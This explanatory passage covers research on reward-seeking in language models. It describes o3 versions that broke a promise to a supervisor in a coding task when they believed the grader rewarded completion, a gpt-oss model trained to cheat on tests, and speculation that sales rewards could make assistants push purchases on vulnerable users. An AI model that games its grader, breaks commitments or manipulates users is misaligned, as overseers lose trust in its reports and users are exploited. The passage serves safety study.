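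### When a model learns to pursue the reward itself

A model might also learn to work out what the program or person scoring its answers will reward, which is called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like one whose goal is to help whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

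The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In terms of odds, the belief about the grader made a broken promise about twice as likely in the early version and 68 times as likely in the late one:

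$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.24/0.76} \approx 2.1, \qquad \frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68$$

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader preferred honesty caused the large change. Its good behavior in that condition seems to have depended on the belief that honesty would score well.

Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate experiment, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

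Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They chose coding partly because coding tasks contain clear clues about grading, and they note that a model might be guided by user satisfaction in ordinary chat but by grading when writing code. The result may also depend on how the developer trains the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect.

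### Would a reward for sales have this effect?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test the still mostly theoretical arguments about when reward-seeking emerges. For example, *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

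A model that only writes ads can do well by learning which offers and phrases get clicks. It gains little from a general strategy of working out what graders reward, so on this theory AdLlama's training was unlikely to produce one. An assistant's training already covers coding, mathematics, conversation and much else. Rewarding it for sales would add one more grader, making its training only slightly more varied. But if the assistant was already inclined to seek reward, it could apply that inclination to selling.

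Such an assistant might learn to recommend more purchases without being trained on sales. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behavior by training them on documents about what graders prefer. The web contains many articles about how AI companies make money from ads, and an assistant that came to believe its developer rewarded purchases might recommend more of them. This is speculative. Each model in the experiment learned from about 20 million words and word fragments written to instill particular beliefs, while articles about advertising are a tiny part of an assistant's training data and often contradict one another.

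No known published experiment has trained a general-purpose assistant on ad clicks or sales and then checked its other behavior. Researchers could train two copies of an assistant on the same mixture of tasks, rewarding only one for purchases, and then compare their advice on products with no sponsor, on whether to buy anything at all, and on personal decisions where there is nothing to sell. The test should include users who say they are lonely, in debt or easily persuaded, since the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues behaved well with almost everyone else.
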